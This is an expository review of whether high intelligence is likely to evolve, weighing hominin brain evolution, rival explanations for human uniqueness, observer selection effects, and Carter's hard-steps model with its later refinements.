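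Mussini explains the recent cluster with the same reasoning as the tree-of-life argument. The palaeontologist Dale Russell plotted the highest known EQ over the last 530 million years and fitted a curve that doubles about every 50 million years. Random change in a fixed number of lineages would produce a slower rise, so Mussini proposes that the number of lineages was also growing exponentially. This is the growing-tree case, in which the logarithm of the largest value rises in proportion to time.

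The match is encouraging but weak. Russell used a few living animals as stand-ins for ancient ones, and his most recent points come from the human line, a choice Lineweaver criticised in Jerison's plot. Palaeontologists also disagree about whether the number of species grew exponentially or levelled off.

If Mussini is right, a planet with animals becomes more likely to produce a technological species as it ages, because more lineages come close to meeting the requirements. Mussini concludes that animals probably give rise to a technological species on almost every planet where they last long enough, and that humans are unlikely to be the last technological species on Earth. Living apes, dolphins, crows and parrots have EQs at least as high as those of the earliest hominins (the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees), whose descendants became technological in less than 10 million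 years.

This speed is Mussini's main reason for thinking the last step was easy. Hundreds of millions of years or more separate the great transitions in the history of life, such as the origin of the complex cell. But we can infer little about how often a process starts from how fast it runs once it has started. A rare trigger followed by a few million years of rapid change would leave the same record as a common trigger.

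### How hominin brains grew

How hominin brains grew may show whether there was such a trigger. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 measurements of the inside of hominin skulls. Because the age, body mass and species of many fossils are uncertain, as is the family tree, they ran each model on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible trees.

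Their models separate change within each species from differences between species. Within species, brains became larger relative to body mass over time. After accounting for that increase and for body mass, the team found no separate trend from earlier to later species, and lineages that had split more often did not have larger brains. This contradicts the idea that brain size increased in brief bursts and otherwise stayed constant. The increase within species was also faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals.

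Püschel and colleagues note that the acceleration fits a feedback in which larger brains support richer social life, culture, technology or language, and these in turn favour larger brains. They did not test for the feedback directly. If it exists, ordinary selection within populations could have enlarged hominin brains without any extraordinary mutation. But a lineage with too little culture for a larger brain to be an advantage would get no acceleration, and apes and crows may be in that position. The hominins still count as one success, since they may all have inherited their starting conditions from the same upright ape.

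### The peacock's tail

Dornhaus expects human-like intelligence to be rare beyond Earth partly because it appeared so late on Earth. The first signs of a fully human degree of innovation date from only about 50,000 years ago, in the last thousandth of one percent of Earth's history, whereas communication is probably more than half as old as the planet. This lateness is weaker evidence than it looks, because Earth had no animals for most of its history and no clever ones until recently.

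A better reason is that nobody knows why human intelligence evolved. Many large mammals live on the African savannah without anything like it. Early human populations did not grow as brains expanded, and may have crashed at times. Living in large groups might favour larger brains, but the evidence from carnivores, birds and insects is mixed.

Dornhaus finds sexual selection the most plausible explanation for human intelligence. If animals choose mates for some trait, it can become exaggerated even when it is useless or harmful for survival, as the peacock's tail did. Human intelligence could be a trait of this kind, which would explain why it grew quickly, had such large drawbacks and appeared in only one species. However, sexual selection usually exaggerates a trait in only one sex. Men and women both have large brains, so both would have had to be choosy about mates.

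Even if Dornhaus is right, the number of lineages still matters. A great many species choose their mates, so there have been many chances for intelligence to become the preferred trait. If the preferred trait is arbitrary, intelligence is improbable in any one lineage, and the tree-of-life argument is meant for outcomes like that. Whether there were enough chances depends on how often animals choose mates for mental ability in a species that can also make tools, and nobody has an estimate.

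### A built-in brake

Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, thinks instead that many species could evolve the necessary changes to the brain. The human brain is more or less a scaled-up primate brain, which got its size mainly by continuing to grow at a foetal rate into infancy. When experimenters gave mice a human-like pattern of activity in a single gene, *Pax6*, the cells that produce neurons increased much as they have in primates. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from Indonesia, had a smaller brain than a chimpanzee but made tools as advanced as those of species with brains three times the size.

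If high intelligence is that easy to reach, something else must stop most lineages from reaching it. Arold proposes that higher intelligence normally does a species more harm than good, because the emotional and social complexity it requires has bad effects. Capuchin monkeys, for example, are inventive foragers and defend one another well, but they spend a lot of time on pointless or harmful social games, and their leading cause of death is fighting with other capuchins. Arold also cites a suggestion that humans are prone to schizophrenia because they evolved language.

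Intelligent animals may also deplete the resources that make their intelligence useful. Long-tailed macaques on some islands in Thailand open shellfish with stones so efficiently that they have severely depleted the supply. The remaining shellfish are smaller, so the monkeys use smaller stones, and the technique may eventually stop being worth the effort.

In the earlier model of drifting traits, this brake would pull traits towards a lower optimum, which extra branches can hardly overcome. But Arold thinks our ancestors escaped it, possibly because their brains enlarged very quickly while they lived at very low densities, typically about ten people per 100 square kilometres. Violent rivalry within the species would have mattered less at such densities. In that case the brake, like the burden of a large brain, depends on how a species lives, so varied branches still help.

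The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal, as Arold says of the capuchins. Capuchins are doing well despite their fights, and mental illness in humans is difficult to compare with anything in wild animals. Arold also accepts that the required traits might each be common but rarely occur together, and that nobody can yet calculate how rarely.

### Language as a second genetic code

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that the obstacle is language. They compare it to the genetic code, which cells use to translate genes into proteins. A code is useless without something to interpret it, and the molecules that read genes are themselves products of genes, so the code and its reader had to become established together. They say language is similar because people maintain the shared conventions for interpreting words largely through words.

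They define an algorithmic bottleneck as a stage that requires, all at once, symbols that stand for something, an interpreter that can act on them, and a loop in which the coded information helps maintain the interpreter. By this definition, the genetic code and symbolic language were algorithmic bottlenecks, but the complex cell was not, however hard it was to evolve.

Prokopenko and colleagues explain the difficulty partly through a game called the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Suppose a stag is worth 4 to each hunter who cooperates, a hare is worth 3, and anyone who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Cooperating is then the better choice only if others do so more than three-quarters of the time. Below that level, the population moves towards hunting hares, and above it, towards hunting stags. A new symbol has the same problem, since it is useless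 until enough others understand it. Language and cooperation also support each other, so a failure in either can undo both. Prokopenko and colleagues think that many lineages come close to the threshold but settle into a stable way of communicating that falls short of language.

Honey bees are a borderline case. A returning bee's dance encodes the direction and distance of food that is out of sight, and other bees can follow it. But bees cannot put one message inside another, deny something or keep a record. Birds and whales combine signals in more elaborate ways, and on this account they may be near the threshold but unlikely to cross it.

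Arold uses similar facts to argue that language is within reach. Young songbirds learn from adult tutors in much the same way that human infants learn to speak, and some of the same genes are involved. Some monkeys combine calls to change their meaning. Both sides therefore agree that many animals have parts of language, but disagree about how hard it is to combine them. The stag hunt does not settle this, because in a family of four or five, a few members who share a new signal already make up most of the group. Hominins also lived in a great many small groups, each with its own chance of starting a convention.

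Prokopenko and colleagues call their proposal a conjecture and do not calculate how often a lineage would cross the threshold, but they do offer a test. Speakers save effort by using few words for many things, while listeners need distinct words to avoid confusion. Human languages seem to come close to the best compromise, and animal communication systems apparently do not. If biologists found a whale or bird whose signals came equally close but that had no cumulative culture, this threshold could not be what separates us from other species.

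### The last humans standing

Dornhaus, Arold, and Prokopenko and colleagues all try to explain why only one species has human-like intelligence, but other species may have had it and died out. Mills and colleagues suggest that such intelligence evolved several times among the hominins, or even among primates generally, and that our species then took over the niche and drove the others to extinction. It is still unclear whether modern humans caused the disappearance of the Neanderthals.

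Neanderthals split from our lineage more than 430,000 years ago and had brains at least as large as ours. According to Mussini, they made multi-part tools in several steps, shaped bone, used fire and wore ornaments, and there is some evidence that their culture was cumulative. Only *Homo sapiens* is known to have made pictures of things, and such pictures became widespread about 40,000 years ago. Before then, Neanderthal technology was not fundamentally different from ours, though nobody can say whether Neanderthals would have built radio telescopes.

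Neanderthals help us locate the difficult step. If they had language and cumulative culture, our common ancestor probably had at least the beginnings of both and had already passed any great obstacle. If they had neither, the obstacle may lie in the last few hundred thousand years of our own lineage.

Exclusion by humans can't explain why no other kind of animal developed technology. Modern humans have been widespread for well under 100,000 years, while dolphins and parrots had tens of millions of years without competition from us. Exclusion can explain why only one human species survives today, and it could prevent other lineages from developing technology in the future.

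### Evidence that would help to decide

| Account | Archaeology that would favour it | Animal behaviour that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual selection (Dornhaus) | Brains grow without any gain in survival or numbers | Animals prefer cleverer mates, and their brains outgrow those of relatives |
| Built-in brake (Arold) | Tool traditions repeatedly vanish after food runs short | The most inventive groups suffer more deadly fights or exhaust their food |
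| Language bottleneck (Prokopenko and colleagues) | Tools change little for a long time, then improve quickly in the one lineage with symbols | Many species have elaborate signals, but none can combine them without limit |
| Exclusion by humans (Mills and colleagues) | Other human species were still improving their tools when ours arrived | Tool use in other primates declines where people move in |
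| Gradual build-up (Mussini) | Tools improve in small steps in several lineages | Animals improve their own tools over generations |

Some of this evidence already exists, and it is mixed. Hominins began to use pigments such as ochre between 300,000 and 400,000 years ago, long before the earliest art depicting animals and people, which dates from 50,000 to 70,000 years ago. This long build-up fits a gradual account better than a sudden one, but Prokopenko and colleagues also expect a slow approach to the threshold. Neanderthal ornaments are evidence against a bottleneck that only *Homo sapiens* passed. They would be stronger evidence if archaeologists could show that Neanderthals invented them before meeting modern humans.

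The monkeys that use stone tools may be the best place to look for a second case. Capuchins walk on two legs to carry stones across savannah-like country to get at food, much as early hominins probably did. Monkeys pounding stones also knock off sharp flakes by accident, and these are almost indistinguishable from what may be some of the earliest hominin cutting tools. Our ancestors may therefore have begun with a habit that other primates share. Stones last far longer than the crows' leaves and twigs, so archaeologists can excavate old monkey sites and compare tools from different periods. Steady improvement would mean that cumulative culture had begun in another lineage, whereas thousands of years of identical stones would suggest that tool use, social life and learning are not enough to start it.

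## What our own existence can and cannot show

Any species that asks how often intelligence evolves will find it in its own ancestry, whether it arises on nearly every planet with life or on only one in a trillion. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only planets that produced observers have anyone to study their history. We therefore can't count our own lineage as an ordinary success in a tally of clever animals.

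The physicist Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, illustrated the mistake with a barn that is losing wheat to mice or rats. The farmer sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap was too small to catch a rat, the mouse is no evidence that mice are to blame. Similarly, the first inhabited planet that anyone examines is their own, so life on Earth is not evidence that life is common, though life on a second planet picked at random would be.

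Shulman and Bostrom (2012) illustrate this point with two scenarios in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper on the difficulty of building human-level artificial intelligence. In one scenario, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and in the other it evolves on only one in 10^1000. In both, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors.

### Evidence from outside our ancestry

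The selection effect covers only our own line of descent and whatever that line needed, so it doesn't apply to the abilities of octopuses or crows. Shulman and Bostrom therefore treat traits outside our ancestry as ordinary evidence. In their example, we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

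The same calculation works for complex cognition. Take the stretch of evolution from the small sea animal that was the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses up to an octopus's ability to solve problems. Suppose that if this stretch is easy, a planet with observers has a 0.5 chance of a second lineage that completes it, and that if it is hard, the chance is 0.001. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds we started with by the ratio of these chances:

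odds of "easy" after the evidence = odds before × (0.5 / 0.001) = odds before × 500

Someone who began with even odds should now be 99.8 percent sure that the stretch is easy. Someone who began at 10,000 to 1 for "hard" should still favour "hard", but only by 20 to 1. Finding no second lineage would have been much weaker evidence for "hard". That outcome has a probability of 0.5 if the stretch is easy and 0.999 if it is hard, so it would only have roughly doubled the odds of "hard".

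The factor of 500 applies only to steps after the last common ancestor and before the level the second lineage reached. Suppose nerve cells evolve on only one living planet in a billion. This would not change the calculation, because every planet with observers like us already has nerve cells. The octopus is therefore evidence about p but not about q, the chance of the shared preconditions. It also doesn't show how likely the steps from an octopus's abilities to a radio telescope are, since only one lineage has completed them.

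Shulman and Bostrom add two reservations. Luck could have played a part in anything that all the lineages share, such as the layout of the Solar System, Earth's geology or an obscure genetic mechanism in the common ancestor. And an animal may solve problems with a kind of brain that can't be developed much further. Chess programs beat every human player, but their methods are hard to adapt to other tasks, and the brains of crows or octopuses might be similarly limited. Even so, Shulman and Bostrom think the clever animals outside our line rule out several of the ways intelligence could be hard to evolve. Our total confidence that it is hard is the sum of our confidence in each way, so ruling some out should lower it.

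### The octopus and the dolphin

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who has written widely on reasoning about observers, tried to take the argument further by combining evidence from two animals. In *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, he first excludes the great apes because their intelligence has the same origin as ours, and he says that only intelligence that arose independently of ours counts.

Dolphins pass this test better. Our last common ancestor with them was a small mammal that lived among the dinosaurs, so the evolutionary stretch from that mammal to a dolphin can't be very hard. Armstrong assumes that this mammal was less intelligent than a modern octopus. If so, octopuses show that evolution can get from a tiny worm-like animal to at least the mammal's level of intelligence, and dolphins show that it can get from there to a dolphin's. Together, these overlapping stretches run from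 almost no brain to one of the most intelligent animals alive.

The argument works only if intelligence lies on something like a single scale, as Armstrong acknowledges. He answers the possible objection that octopuses have little social intelligence by saying that the same argument would work with social insects. Barton and Barrett, who deny that any general ability underlies animal cognition, would reject the idea of such a scale.

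There is also a gap where the two stretches meet, because the octopus lineage reached its level with a different kind of brain from the mammal brain that the dolphin lineage started with. The small mammal from which dolphins descend was our ancestor too, so the selection effect covers everything it had evolved. If its kind of brain was rare and had unusual room to grow, all mammals benefited from the same luck, and the octopus is no evidence about how often such brains evolve. Crows and parrots narrow this gap, because their ancestors separated from ours long before there were mammals and probably evolved most of their sensory circuits separately.

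In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) reasoned that space looks dead, so at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads among the stars must be extremely improbable. Armstrong wanted to locate that step and guesses that it came before the first central nervous system. If so, the tree-of-life argument would be sound for planets with animals and nearly useless for planets with only microbes.

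### Sampling observers

The calculations so far follow the self-sampling assumption, the rule that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, or from some group of them such as evolved intelligent beings. Under this rule, other lineages can provide evidence about whether high intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, but our own existence can't.

Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. In an extreme example from Shulman and Bostrom, the easy scenario has 10^1000 times as many civilisations, so the rule makes it 10^1000 times as likely before we consider any fossil evidence. They point out that the rule would also make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if we gave that any chance beforehand. People who reject the rule because they find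 this absurd have to rely on the biological evidence.

### Carter's argument from timing

Part of that evidence is when we appeared. Carter noticed that evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, and that the Sun's lifetime is about 10 billion years. The two figures are close, although a star's lifetime has no obvious connection to the pace of evolution.

Carter compared three possibilities for how long intelligence typically takes to evolve. If it takes much less than a star's lifetime, say 100 million years, we should have appeared when Earth was young. If it takes about as long as a star lasts, two unrelated processes would happen to take about the same time, which Carter thought implausible without a reason. If it takes far longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and on the few that did, it would have to evolve before the star changed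 too much, often after much of the available time had passed. Carter concluded that the third possibility was the most likely.

The typical time in this argument is the time a whole planet needs, counting all its lineages. Carter's conclusion is therefore about Np, the expected number of successes per planet, not p, the chance that a single lineage succeeds. If he is right, the number of lineages on a planet, however large, is too small to make up for the low value of p.

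Carter then supposed that the route to intelligence included some hard steps, necessary evolutionary steps whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. The model makes a surprising prediction about when they happen on the rare planets that complete them. An event with a tiny, constant chance per year is about equally likely to occur in any year. So if it did occur once within a certain period, its date is like a point placed at random on a line. Several hard steps are like several random points, which divide the line into gaps of equal average length, including the gap after the last point. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the general rule. If n hard steps occur within a habitable time T, the average date of step number m is:

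date of step m = m × T / (n + 1)

The formula does not include the difficulty of the steps. A step that would take 10 billion years on average and one that would take 10 trillion leave the same gaps, because we can only observe cases where the steps happened early enough for us to evolve.

Hanson illustrated this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials with ten numbers each, so each lock takes ten times as long as the one before it. The person opens all five within the hour in only about one attempt in 10,000, and these are the times in those attempts:

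| Lock | Average time with no limit | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | | 14 minutes |

The easy locks take about their usual time. The two hardest take equally long, although one is ten times harder than the other, and the same amount of time is left at the end. Hanson applies this only to steps that evolution can keep attempting. A planet gets only one attempt at some things, such as forming in the right kind of solar system, and these don't affect the timing.

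### How many hard steps

If the gaps are about equal, the time left over limits how many hard steps there can have been. Carter's figure of 10 billion years left more than half of the time unused, so he settled on one or two hard steps. Later climate models shortened the remaining time to about a billion years, after which the brightening Sun will probably have made Earth uninhabitable for complex life. On that estimate, we appeared when roughly 80 percent of the time had gone.

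| Number of hard steps | Average point at which the last one occurs | Chance of finishing within the first 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 7 | 88% | 21% |
| 12 | 92% | 7% |
| 100 | 99% | About 1 in 5 billion |

Four hard steps fit best, but any number from one to about a dozen is believable. Hundreds are too many, because we should then have appeared just before Earth became uninhabitable. This rules out one way for intelligence to be extremely improbable, through a long chain of lucky accidents that were each expected to take longer than a planet's lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom add that more than one hard step is very unlikely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our lineage split from that of the chimpanzees, because hard steps are typically about a billion years apart.

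Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of hard steps. All eight include the origin of life and the origin of humans, six include the complex cell, five include the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and only one includes animal intelligence. So people who have used this model to argue that intelligence is rare mostly agree that complex cognition was not the obstacle. They place the difficulty before animals branched, or at the very end, in our own lineage.

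The five most popular candidates occurred between 0.5 and 1.4 billion years apart, which fits the prediction of roughly even gaps. This is a weak test, though, because randomly timed events are seldom evenly spaced. Hanson calculates that a single gap should typically differ from the average gap by at least 75%, so many other histories would have fitted too.

### An estimate and what it depends on

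Snyder-Beattie and colleagues quantified Carter's argument using four steps: life, the complex cell, sex and human intelligence. They treated each step's average waiting time as unknown, with every power of ten equally likely from 10^−14 billion years, roughly the time a fast bacterium takes to divide, to 10^10 billion years. They then calculated which waiting times fit the dates of the steps on Earth, given that we could only have observed a planet where all four happened in time.

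Before they used the dates, 18 percent of the possible combinations gave a planet like Earth more than a 1 percent chance of completing all four steps. With the dates, the share fell to 0.03 percent. Nearly 99 percent of the weight was on combinations with a chance below one in a trillion, and 89 percent was on combinations with a chance below one in 10^24, or about one success among all the stars in the observable universe. They conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare if it needs similar steps elsewhere.

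The dates rule out very fast steps, which made up nearly all of the favourable 18 percent, but they are little help in distinguishing moderately slow steps from extremely slow ones. To see this, we can assume that the four steps have the same average waiting time and compare how well different values of it fit our arrival at the 80 percent mark.

| Average wait per step, as a share of the habitable time | Planets that finish all four steps | Fit with our arrival date (extremely slow steps = 1) |
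|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 99% | 0.14 |
| One-fifth | 73% | 0.65 |
| One-half | 14% | 0.94 |
| Equal to it | 2% | 0.99 |
| Ten times | About 1 in 260,000 | 1.00 |

If each of the four steps takes a fifth of the habitable time on average, intelligence evolves on nearly three planets in four. Our arrival date fits that case almost as well as it fits the case where intelligence is practically impossible, with a ratio of only about 1.5 to 1. Most of the estimate therefore comes from the range of speeds that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for each step. Only about one power of ten in that range is both slow enough to fit the dates and fast enough to make success likely, while about ten powers of ten are slower. All four steps would have to fall within that one power of ten, and the chance of that is around one in 10,000.

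Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that the weight given to very long waits depends on the choice of range, not on the fossil record. They calculate that there are even odds of intelligence having more than a 10 percent chance of arising per planet only if we assume that no step could take longer than about 4 billion years on average. They consider that assumption unreasonable, mainly because a step may need an exact combination of parts. If each of 100 parts can take two forms, a random attempt has about a 1 in 10^30 chance of finding the right combination.

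This is a good reason to take very long waits seriously for the origin of life, when natural selection did not yet exist to preserve a half-finished combination. It is a weaker reason for any step that could evolve in stages through selection. Brains are the clearest example, since living animals have brains of many different sizes. Researchers disagree about whether the final step to human language and intelligence had any useful intermediate stages.

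Evidence that complex cells evolved twice would tell us far more about how likely they are than evidence that they evolved earlier. Under the model, even if fossils showed complex cells 3 billion years ago, the average wait for them to evolve could still be more than a trillion years. A second origin would rule out extremely long waits, because if waits were that long, even one success in the time available would have been a great stroke of luck. Multicellular life is thought to have evolved more than 40 times, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not regard it as a rare step. By the same test, the evolution of complex cognition from a simple nervous system is not a rare step either. Their estimate is therefore compatible with the claim that a planet with animals will probably produce clever ones.

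Under the self-indication assumption their result reverses, and fast steps that reliably lead to intelligence become the most probable.

### A slow planet instead of rare luck

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no reason for its long delay on Earth. Mills and colleagues reply that such reasons are not hard to find. The air contained almost no oxygen for the first half of the planet's history. Animals need some, though nobody knows exactly how little the first ones needed. People need more than half of the present level to live permanently, judging by the highest settlements, and an open fire needs almost 90 percent. Oxygen reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, so a species that smelts metal could have lived only in about the last 9 percent of Earth's history.

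On this view, each of the proposed hard steps happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it, and we appeared late in Earth's habitable time because conditions did not suit us until then. Some of the steps may look unique because evidence of other occurrences was lost, or because established lineages kept newcomers from repeating them.

Mills and colleagues give an example of how easily evidence of a second origin could disappear. The ancestors of plants and many algae acquired photosynthesis over a billion years ago by taking in a bacterium that became a permanent part of their cells. Biologists long regarded this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium only about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had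 lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that the last two steps had to wait for enough oxygen and then happened quickly. More than 60 percent of the weight remained on chances below one in a trillion. But that figure depends on the same very wide range of waiting times, so it doesn't refute the alternative.

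Mills and colleagues say they have offered an alternative to the hard-steps model, not disproved it. Earth's oxygen came from photosynthesis, so if oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was unlikely to evolve, a hard step still caused the long delay. They think that once this kind of photosynthesis had evolved, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time, but they allow that oxygen could rise more slowly on some planets or never rise.

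If they are right, the timing of our arrival is no longer evidence that intelligence is rare, though it isn't evidence that intelligence is common either. Their account also helps the tree-of-life argument, because it means the branches had much less time to evolve intelligence than the age of the Earth suggests. Animals large and active enough to be clever could have existed for only a few hundred million years, and in that time several lineages evolved complex cognition.

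### Hard steps with delays

Andrew Watson, an Earth scientist at the University of Exeter, accepts much of this history but keeps the hard steps. He argues that a rare biological event can start a change in the whole planet that takes hundreds of millions of years, and that the next step can't happen until the change is complete. If these delays add up to a total of D, the average date of the last step becomes:

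date of the last step = (n × T + D) / (n + 1)

With a habitable time of 5.7 billion years, delays of 1.5 billion years and humans at the 80 percent mark, the number of steps, n, is between two and three instead of four. Watson counts the emergence of humans as one of these steps and suggests that the others were oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and probably the complex cell. He is less sure about the complex cell because it appeared fairly soon after oxygen. He leaves out many-celled bodies because they evolved repeatedly, and thinks the origin of life may have been easy.

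He includes humans because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Mussini's account suggests a reason, since in a growing tree of life such a species would normally arrive late, even without a hard step at the end.

Two kinds of observation could help to decide between the accounts:

- **Air on other planets.** If photosynthesis that releases oxygen is a hard step, astronomers should find almost no planets with oxygen-rich air like ours, even if microbes are common. If there are no hard steps, most planets where life lasts long enough should develop it. Some chemical reactions also produce oxygen without life, so Watson recommends looking for oxygen together with a gas such as methane, which would soon disappear unless something kept producing it.
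- **Planets around red dwarfs.** These small stars can last a trillion years, which would give hard steps far more time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if their planets were as habitable as Earth, a planet there would be between 10,000 and 10 billion times as likely to complete the steps. Most observers would then live near red dwarfs, and we do not. The hard-steps model therefore predicts that something makes those planets unsuitable for complex life.

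### Whether other life must take our steps

All of these estimates describe the steps on our own branch. In "A Lonely Universe" (Inference, 2022), Lineweaver reviews the work by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues and explains their method with the example of a crow that has 50 minutes to solve a set of puzzles of unknown difficulty. The puzzles it solves quickly are probably easy, and those it solves late are probably hard. On this scale, we are 40 minutes into the test, and human-like intelligence appeared about a second ago.

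He objects that results from a crow apply only to other crows. Complex cells, sex with the gene shuffling that complex cells use, and human-like intelligence all arose in our lineage, while hundreds of other major lineages on Earth developed none of them. He therefore sees no reason to expect these steps among creatures unrelated to us. He compares trying to calculate their timing to using the history of English to predict when a particular vowel change will happen on other planets.

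Lineweaver agrees that human-like intelligence is probably rare, but his objection affects the tree-of-life argument in two opposite ways. If life elsewhere need not repeat our steps, we can't expect its branches to produce anything like us, even over billions of years. But then we also can't infer from the slow pace of our own steps how fast life elsewhere evolves, and the other pathways that Sagan wanted to add up remain possible. For example, life on a world with no complex cells might build large, active bodies some other way.

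Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if there were much easier routes to intelligence, most observers would have arrived by one of them, so we should expect to find such a route in our own past. If histories with steps like ours accounted for less than 5 percent of all civilisations, we would be an exception rarer than one in 20. Sagan's sum over all pathways is therefore unlikely to be more than about 20 times the chance of a history like ours.

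That limit depends on how broadly one defines "a history like ours". Described in enough detail, any history is a rare exception, even that of a species that took the easiest route available. The reasoning therefore works only for broad features, such as whether the observers' ancestors had complex cells or how long they took to evolve. Even then, it limits the sum only in proportion to the probability of our own pathway, which nobody knows.
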